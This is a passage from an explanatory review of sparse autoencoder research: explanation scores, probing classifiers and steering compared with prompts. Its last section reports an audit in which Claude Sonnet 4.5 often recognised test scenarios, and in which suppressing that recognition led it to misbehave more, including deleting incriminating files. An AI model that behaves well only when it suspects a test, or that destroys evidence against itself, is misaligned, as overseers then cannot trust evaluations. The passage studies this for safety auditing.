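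Choosing a dictionary's size by its explanation score can even lead to a worse choice. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the size from about 4,000 to about 65,000 features, explanation scores generally rose. But absorption got worse for every dictionary design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs became worse at removing spurious correlations.

They suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into fragments. A narrow fragment is probably easier to label than a broad concept, but removing the whole concept requires finding all of its fragments. The decline could instead have come from switching off a fixed number of features in the test, since 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. However, most designs still got worse with larger dictionaries when the team varied the number from 5 to 500.

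Another comparison used SAEs trained on two versions of Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model did much better at sparse probing and at removing spurious correlations, but their explanation scores were only slightly higher. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so its features can follow simple patterns in the text that are easy to describe. A good label therefore isn't strong evidence that the model has learned the concept.

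SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against each other, which is not enough to test whether they are useful. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so the top-ranked SAE could still be worse than using no SAE. Chanin has also examined how reliable such benchmarks are.

### Averages can hide the features that matter

An SAE can also earn a high average explanation score when most of what it does can't be interpreted. Smith and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose an SAE has $M$ features for activations of $N$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $N$. All but $N$ features detect one specific pair of adjacent words each, which makes them easy to label and rarely active. The remaining $N$ features reconstruct everything else, and nobody can interpret them.

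Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the SAE have 100,000 features, of which 96,000 detect word pairs and have an explanation score of 0.9 each, while the other 4,000 score 0.1. The plain average is

$$0.96 \times 0.9 + 0.04 \times 0.1 \approx 0.87$$

Although this looks excellent, someone who looked up the features active on a typical token would understand almost nothing, because perhaps one would be a word-pair feature and the other 2,000 would be unreadable.

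The remedy is to weight each feature's score $s_i$ by how often the feature is active, $f_i$:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

In the example, the weighted score is $(1 \times 0.9 + 2000 \times 0.1)/2001$, or about 0.10. It averages over every time a feature is active, which is closer to what people encounter when they use an SAE.

A real SAE would not be this bad, because keeping 2,000 features active would incur a large sparsity penalty. But two popular designs, JumpReLU and TopK, produce some features that are active on a large share of tokens and often seem unreadable. This happens because the penalty in these designs controls only the average frequency, so a few very common features don't increase it if the others are rare enough.

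Smith and colleagues compared several SAE designs using both plain and weighted average scores. The plain averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that nearly all SAEs became less readable as more features were active per token. They also changed the JumpReLU penalty to discourage very common features. This removed most of those features and slightly worsened reconstruction, and the weighted scores tended to improve.

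They are not sure the change is an improvement. The common features might be meaningful in a way nobody yet understands, or the new penalty might break them into rarer features that are equally unreadable. They also didn't test the new SAEs on steering or probing.

Weighting scores by how often each feature is active makes the average more representative, but the average still doesn't measure usefulness. A feature that is active only when a model is about to do something harmful could be the most valuable one in an audit. If that happens once in a million tokens, the feature's label hardly affects the weighted score.

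### Agreement with experts

Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with published experts on six circuits. These consist mostly of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The experts had sorted the parts of each circuit into groups and described what each group does. The agent described a part, and a judge model, GPT-5, matched its description to one of the experts' descriptions. The agent got credit if the judge picked the group the experts had put that part in.

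This is a multiple-choice test, and sometimes an easy one, because the circuits had between two and seven groups. A judge that picked at random would be right half the time on the circuit with two groups, where the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

The experts' descriptions were also wrong for some components. One circuit keeps track of which object is in which box, and experts had described 40 of its heads as fetching the correct object. When the team tested these heads on 500 examples, some did not behave that way. An agent that described such a head accurately would lose credit for disagreeing with the published account.

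The agent's memorization was hard to detect from its work. Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the circuit that completes sentences with the right person's name, but it didn't mention knowing the circuit while analysing it, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. Its answers were also imperfect, even though it had effectively seen the solution. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit, so it wasn't independent of the published account.

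Claude could guess the outline of the box-tracking circuit, although it said it did not know the paper. An informed guess is likely to succeed because only a few circuits are well studied and they do fairly predictable things.

When the team scrambled the experimental results for the name circuit, accuracy barely changed until more than 70% of them were scrambled. Up to that point, the agent may have relied on memory or recognised the real pattern despite the noise.

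Comparing final answers also ignores good experimental work. For one head in the name circuit, the agent tried sentences about companies instead of people and concluded that the head responds only to human names. The published description doesn't cover companies, so the agent's score is the same whether this conclusion is true or false.

As a partial alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert account. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The team swapped the weights that determine where a head looks and, separately, those that determine what it passes on. The average change in the model's predictions gives a distance between the two heads. They then scored each grouping with the silhouette score, which for a single head is

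$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b$ is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for a head in a tight, well-separated group and negative for a head that is closer on average to another group than to its own.

On the five circuits where the team reports this test, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but mostly worse than the experts'. One of its groupings for a circuit that completes acronyms scored 0.30, against 0.16 for the experts', but it was the best of many runs.

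On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts, but on the fifth there was almost no relationship between score and agreement.

The team presents the method as a proof of concept. The method makes memorised answers less of a concern, because a grouping scores well only if the heads are interchangeable in the model. But it evaluates only the grouping, so an agent that correctly grouped three heads and then described their function wrongly would score the same as one that described it correctly.

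## Do dictionary features detect concepts better than simple probes?

Explanation scores and agreement with experts measure usefulness only indirectly. Detecting a concept in a text is a task on which researchers can measure it directly. The standard tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. If $x$ is the list of activations at one token, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

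where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for texts with the property and low for the rest. Researchers call this probe dense because it puts a weight on every activation, and a mid-sized model has several thousand of them. With a few hundred training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data, and some of them rely on accidental patterns.

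An SAE probe uses the activity $h_i$ of a small set $I$ of features instead:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in I} v_i h_i + c\Big)$$

If SAE features stand for real concepts, a probe that uses them should have fewer ways to go wrong. For example, a detector of harmful requests that uses only features for violence and danger can't learn to rely on punctuation. But an SAE loses some information, so Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. both expected SAE probes to have no advantage when data were plentiful and clean. They predicted an advantage when the training data were poor or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

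### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, ranging from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. The team worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text.

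The five baselines were logistic regression (the linear probe described above), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a method that combines many decision trees, and a small neural network. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, picked from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features.

In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, validation scores favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Making SAE probes available slightly lowered the average held-out AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The team then made the tasks harder in four ways:

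| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts translated, reworded or otherwise altered (8 tasks) | Often worse than logistic regression |

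Validation scores favoured SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in some of these conditions, but those probes did no better on the held-out data.

The last row is the strongest evidence against the prediction, because a few meaningful features should have helped most when the data shifted. The "living rooms" feature shows what went wrong. It is inactive on the French translation of the phrase, so its AUROC for detecting the phrase was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French.

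The team also tested whether AI-written labels could improve the probes. For three of the shifted tasks, one language model labelled the eight features in the probe and another ranked them by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so the main problem was that even the relevant features didn't generalise.

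A feature can be useful even when its label is wrong. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Its success on this task is evidence that the feature detects places in Italy and that its label is wrong.

Better SAEs might have changed the result, so the team compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant.

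### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their probes had to detect harmful requests, regardless of whether the model would refuse them. The training data combined harmful requests from a public benchmark with ordinary instructions. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with known tricks and added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model only to count the words in an alarming text.

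The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with tricks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted set. SAE probes could at best have matched it, and they did not. Probes with a single feature could not fit the training data well. With five or more features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on the shifted set, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

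To find out whether the SAE had lost something important, they trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the real activations $x$. The table shows how much performance this cost:

| SAE | Training data | Held-out, same kind | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With an AUROC loss of 0.048, the probe misranks about one in twenty pairs of harmful and harmless requests, compared with about one in a thousand for the dense probe on real activations. The missing information mattered mainly when the data changed, since the loss on familiar data is too small to notice.

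Finetuning the original SAEs on real conversations closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chats worked about as well, and none of the other variations made a clear difference.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, and think that a mixture of them is likely:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary.
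- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly or missed some of them.
- The dictionary may contain features for accidental patterns as well as for real ones, so that a probe limited to a few features can still pick the wrong ones.

If the last explanation is right, using few features doesn't protect a probe from accidental patterns, and even an ideal SAE might lose to a linear probe. The team says it is now much less sure of its prediction that an ideal SAE should win. A loss on this task is therefore evidence that the features aren't useful for it, but weaker evidence that they are false.

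### The advantage from pooling across tokens

The best early evidence for SAE probes came from Anthropic. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Signs of harm can appear anywhere in a prompt, so they tried max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activity across all tokens:

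$$\tilde{h}_i = \max_t h_{t,i}$$

With max-pooling, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on the team's "human" dataset. The largest gap was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or written in a computer encoding, where the features had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90. This is the kind of advantage originally predicted. But the result comes from a single subject, with an SAE trained on extra biology text, and the team presented the work as preliminary.

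Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. The Anthropic team had also max-pooled the raw activations, but the highest value of a single activation means little when concepts are spread across many of them. Kantamneni and colleagues instead built a probe that learns which tokens to use:

$$s = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

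Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The learned list $q$ determines how much weight $a_t$ each token gets, and $v$ measures the property at that token. This method is called attention pooling, after the mechanism language models use to combine information from different tokens.

| Comparison | Share of datasets where SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Last-token SAE probe against last-token baselines | 2.2% |
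| Max-pooled SAE probe against last-token baselines | 19.6% |
| Best SAE probe against best baseline, with attention pooling allowed | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from using the whole text, which a probe can do without an SAE. The team sampled 60 datasets for the pooling test, but the table's percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop in the last row may reflect a difference of only five datasets.

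In a forum post about the paper, its lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, write that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared during the project once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, and they describe the final results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more positive conclusion. They added up each feature's activity over all tokens, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on these yes-or-no values for the entire dictionary. On toxic text in several languages, the classifier had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on last-token activations. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real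 with the share of real cases that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Features from a 2-billion-parameter model also predicted whether a 9-billion-parameter model would answer questions correctly, nearly as well as the larger model's own features did.

These results don't rescue the original prediction, because a classifier with at least 16,000 inputs is not a small set of readable features. When Gallifant and colleagues selected only 10 to 50 features for the toxicity task, the F1 scores were 0.75 to 0.80, below the last-token probe. (In another comparison, which included transfer between languages, the small sets had a better average score than the whole dictionary but a lower best score.)

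Kantamneni and colleagues replied that the baseline used only one token, and that converting features to yes-or-no values did not significantly improve results in their own tests. Gallifant and colleagues think differences in the tasks and in how each team selected features may explain the disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that both teams tested pooling, so pooling alone can't explain the disagreement. Settling the question would take an experiment with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

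Evidence from a much larger model also favours dictionary features. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested probes on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary of about 512,000 features. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on 1,000 max-pooled SAE features generally beat probes on the last token's raw activations. With the most training data, even 10 features were competitive at detecting harassment.

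But the SAE's sparsity may not be the reason for the gain. Tillman and Mossing got similar results from the values the SAE computes before it sets most features to zero. They also tested an alternative that needs no SAE, called prompted probing. They add a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and train a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the question. This worked better than SAE probes when there was little training data and about as well when there was a lot. It also generalised at least as well as an ordinary probe in all four tests with shifted data, while SAE probes generalised worse than the ordinary probe in two of them.

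Prompted probing asks the model an extra question, which takes more computation with each use. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when that isn't practical, but they didn't compare SAE probes with attention pooling, which would also avoid the extra question.

### Finding flaws in the data

Features have been more convincing as a tool for finding flaws in datasets. In an early version of the harmful-request study, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless data included questions, but the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

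The team removed this and similar formatting differences before running the main comparison. This also helped the dense probe, because it could no longer learn the same shortcuts. The final results therefore understate what the SAE contributed to the project.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw. One feature that responded to academic formatting instructions counted strongly towards a "harmless" verdict, because such instructions appeared mostly in the harmless synthetic prompts. The team then added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, and both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of them harmless. When the team looked for weaknesses by examining individual raw activations, the phrases they found had far less effect.

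This result comes close to passing the usefulness test. A finding about one feature revealed a serious weakness in a classifier that didn't use features, and the alternative method, examining individual activations, missed it. But that was a weak alternative, because individual activations are hard to interpret.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE feature with an ordinary linear probe on a dataset of text written by people and by ChatGPT. The feature responded mostly to full stops, and it distinguished the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The team then ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. Its highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, so the probe could have exposed the same flaw in the dataset.

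They also examined CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than logistic regression when judged against the majority vote. Part of this advantage may be automatic, because a classifier scores higher on those sentences the less it agrees with the original labels. On the full set of corrected labels, the two were about equally accurate, and logistic regression also flagged many of the bad labels.

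Baselines could therefore reproduce these discoveries, but in each case the researchers already knew what to look for. Kantamneni and Engels say the work was much easier with features, because websites already provide labels and example texts for them. They also note that a linear probe combines everything into one score, so if the accidental pattern is only the second or third most important, the probe's highest-scoring tokens may not reveal it, whereas a list of features might. They think SAEs might beat baselines in a test with a short time limit for this work, but they didn't run one.

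### Later results

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that SAE probes do no better than dense ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two at detecting deception in Gemma 2 27B. On most datasets, the SAE features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse, but they did somewhat better in one setting where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals.

Two studies help to explain why SAE probes perform weakly on real models. Both use artificial activations built from known features, so each concept is certain to be present as a direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined 16,384 known features into lists of 768 numbers, with complications found in real models, such as features that tend to occur together. SAE probes performed weakly here too, and none of the five SAE designs got a perfect score. The SAEs had only 4,096 features each,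 as the benchmark recommends, but the conditions were otherwise close to ideal for an SAE.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to locate the fault. An SAE's encoder estimates in one step which features are active. Classical sparse coding instead searches for the best combination separately for each input:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Wh\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

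Here $W$ holds the dictionary's directions. The team tested both approaches on new combinations of familiar features. Sparse coding with the true directions reached about 97% accuracy, so the problem is solvable. Replacing an SAE's encoder with sparse coding, while keeping the SAE's learned directions, made little difference. The main fault was therefore that the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

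When sparse coding learned its own directions, it beat a linear probe by 92% to 83% in artificial data with up to 500 features, but fell behind when there were many more. The team also compared the methods on real activations, using eight text-classification datasets:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
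| Sparse coding with its own dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beats the linear probe by only 0.17 percentage points on each model. The real datasets also didn't test new combinations of concepts, which is where the method should help most. The results are a reason to work on better dictionaries, but they don't show that a better dictionary would give a practical advantage.

A faulty dictionary also causes problems when researchers use features to explain a probe that already works. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a linear probe for deception on Qwen3-8B and selected 50 features that could reproduce the probe's output. Removing them changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on SAE reconstructions but only 2.1% on the real activations. Someone who tested only the reconstructions would have thought these features explained the probe, when it could do almost as well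 without them.

All of these comparisons give the probe labelled examples of the concept. For a known concept with labels, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe, and they think SAEs are more promising for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports a gain in a setting between the two, where detectors learn only from safe examples and have to flag anything unusual. An ordinary probe can't be trained there because it needs unsafe examples too. Giving an existing anomaly detector SAE features instead of raw activations raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. That is a much larger gain than SAEs have brought to supervised probing, although at 0.806 the detector still ranks about one in five pairs of safe and unsafe examples in the wrong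 order.

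## Do dictionary features steer a model better than a prompt?

A feature that detects a concept poorly might still work well for steering a model. *Golden Gate Claude*, the demonstration that made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) famous, used steering to make a chatbot talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, but a prompt can also do that. Two studies compared prompts and features under the same conditions, and prompts worked better in both.

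### Adding a direction to the activations

To steer a model, researchers choose a layer and replace its activations $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

at every token. Here $d$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. In SAE steering, $d$ is the feature's direction. Some researchers instead set the feature's activity to a fixed value $c$, run the decoder, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If $h_f$ is the feature's normal activity, this gives

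$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - h_f)\,d + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c - h_f)\,d$$

which is the same operation with a strength that varies from token to token.

The simplest way to get a direction without an SAE is the difference of means. Researchers collect activations from texts that contain the concept (the set $P$) and from texts that don't (the set $N$), and subtract one average from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

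What the two sets share mostly cancels out. The method needs labelled examples of the concept, whereas a feature already has a direction and a label.

Both kinds of steering are sensitive to strength. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show this by steering Gemma 2 with a feature for hair as it continues "She saw a". At low strength nothing changed. At a well-chosen strength the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess", and at high strength it wrote "hair hair hair" until it ran out of space. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the strength for each method.

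### The AxBench comparison

The standard test is *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (ICML 2025). They took 500 concepts from the labels that a language model had written for features in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They then tried to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions, testing two layers in each model. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the steering strength and another five to measure the result.

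The total for each answer is the steering score that Wang and colleagues also used, which is the harmonic mean of a judge model's ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$):

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, publish rated answers that show how a single zero rating makes the total zero. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so the total was 0, although the ordinary average is 1. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. That answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a total of 3/(0.5 + 0.5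 + 1) = 1.5.

​Without this rule, a model that wrote about Beijing whatever the question would collect half of the available marks.

The averages over both models and all four layers were far apart:

| Method | How it works | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
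| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Uses the feature that carries the label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting averaged about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE score stayed near 0.165 on both, so the gap grew with model size. Each answer's total is either 0 or between 1 and 2. These averages therefore imply that, across both models, at most 17% of the SAE answers had any success, compared with at least 45% of the prompted answers.

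The SAE's disadvantage against other single directions varies more. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, had a win rate of 81.8% against the SAE. Difference of means had a win rate of only 58.7%, and its average score is nearly the same as the SAE's at layer 31 of the larger model. So most of the evidence against SAE steering comes from prompting and from methods that train on the concept.

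Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the prompt baseline can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters only for tasks where asking is impossible or unreliable, since anyone who wants text about baseball can ask for it.

 

Taking the concepts from SAE labels could have helped the SAEs, because every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. It could also have hurt them. If a label was wrong, the SAE steered with the wrong feature, while the other methods learned from examples of what the label described. Wu and colleagues partly blame the machine-written labels for the poor results, and their detection test supports them up to a point:

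| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

In the middle row, the team ignored the labels and picked the feature whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This closed most of the gap in detection, so for many concepts the dictionary contained a much better detector than the feature with the matching label. Bad labels can therefore explain why SAEs detected concepts poorly in this test. But the features chosen by activity steered no better than the ones chosen by label.

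### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong features, and they select features by output score instead. They compute the score in three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly.
2. Run the model once on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified.
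3. Find which of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions, and note its rank $r$ and probability $p$.

With $|V|$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

The vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is almost 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the increase in that token's probability. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor and requires no examples of the concept. The hair feature scored 0.81. A feature that is active on the word "primary" scored 0.000005, and amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school".

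Features with high output scores are mostly in the last third of the model's layers, and those in the first half have scores near zero. A threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of a random sample of features. On the AxBench concepts, stricter thresholds gave better steering on Gemma 2 9B:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
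| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. That figure compares their results with the published AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement, because their unfiltered scores were already higher than the published ones. The strictest filter multiplied those unfiltered scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

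They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and they also changed the scoring by averaging each rating over the five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, rather than after. For example, if one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 1, both get 0 when scored separately. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for each, so the final score is 1. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises scores most when a method often fails on one rating or another, as steering does.

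The baseline scores in their comparison, including the prompt's, are those published by Wu and colleagues, who used the other judge and the other order of arithmetic. The filter also discards concepts, so the SAE's score of 0.546 covers only concepts for which it has a feature with a strong effect, while LoRA's 0.602 covers all of them. Someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept may find that no feature for it passes the threshold. Even with these advantages, the filtered features reached only about half of the prompt's score.

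Filtering features by output score may not always help. A later paper, *From Input to Output* (2026), introduces an agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. A language model then uses those descriptions to judge whether the feature will steer well. On 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B, the researchers varied how many features to keep and measured the area under the curve of steering scores. Their selection method beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter on this model and layer.

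That is a modest success for AI-written descriptions, since a description that covered the output helped to pick better features. But the 23.2% improvement only raised the average from 0.140, without filtering, to about 0.17. Selection can also fail because no single feature covers the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that features that point in a similar direction to a linear probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that the SAE has split the concept among several features.

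### Replacing the machine-written labels

Jørgensen and Hansen call their May 2026 paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They changed where the labels come from. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and Jørgensen and Hansen matched these tags to SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and they treated the feature as predicting the tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They scored each match with a version of F1:

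$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + k\,FP + FN}, \qquad k = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$ counts the posts that the feature correctly predicts to have the tag, $FP$ the posts it wrongly predicts to have it, and $FN$ the tagged posts it misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $k$ is about 10, so a false positive is penalised ten times as heavily as a false negative. This favours high thresholds, at which a feature picks out posts mainly about the topic and excludes those that only mention it in passing.

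They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches for each of eleven forums. They also tuned each feature's steering strength separately, repeatedly choosing it on 15 of 20 instructions and testing it on the other five.

On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA did in Wu and colleagues' published results. The improvement also appeared at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used in any tuning. When they steered with 100 random features and the original machine-written labels, they got scores close to those in AxBench, so an easier test procedure probably doesn't explain the gain.

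They re-ran the prompt baseline on the new labels, and it also improved and stayed ahead. They attribute the improvement to simple tags being easier for a model to interpret than typical machine-written labels. LoRA would probably improve on the new labels too, but their comparison uses its published score on the original AxBench concepts. The claim that SAEs nearly match LoRA therefore compares SAE features on easy, well-matched concepts with LoRA on harder ones.

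The paper helps separate the effect of the label from the effect of the feature. The features the procedure selected steered better than random ones even when the judge used their original machine-written labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better features. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, which is surprising given the results of Arad and colleagues. Using a very sparse SAE also made little difference, although Wang and colleagues had found a closer link between explanation scores and steering in sparser SAEs.

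The judge model may also underrate the effect of steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature for Spain, the model wrote the comment and message in a piece of code in Spanish, but the judge gave the answer a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence of a bias towards one method.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with features in products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and think its value is in research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a feature does. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs, so their positive result depends on one family of models. The result is mixed for AI-generated findings, because the features became more useful after human tags replaced the AI-written labels.

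### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests

Prompting is less promising when the aim is to change what a model believes about its situation. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such a case from an audit before the model's 2025 release. One test used 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real situations.

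A prompt could insist that the scenario is real, but a model that suspects a test may not believe it. More realistic scenarios would be another solution, but Google DeepMind says these are hard to produce because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Anthropic instead looked for directions related to recognising tests and subtracted them from the activations at every token.

The team tried 14 directions. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, one sentence described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing and the other described it as an AI having a conversation with a user. The pair's direction is the difference between the activations at the last token of each prompt, which is a difference of means with one example in each set.

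Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to between 1% and 5% for many directions, stayed at zero for others, and reached 8–9% at most. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. It deleted them after the team subtracted the direction derived from the testing and conversation prompts. This suggests that the model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that this recognition can affect what it does.

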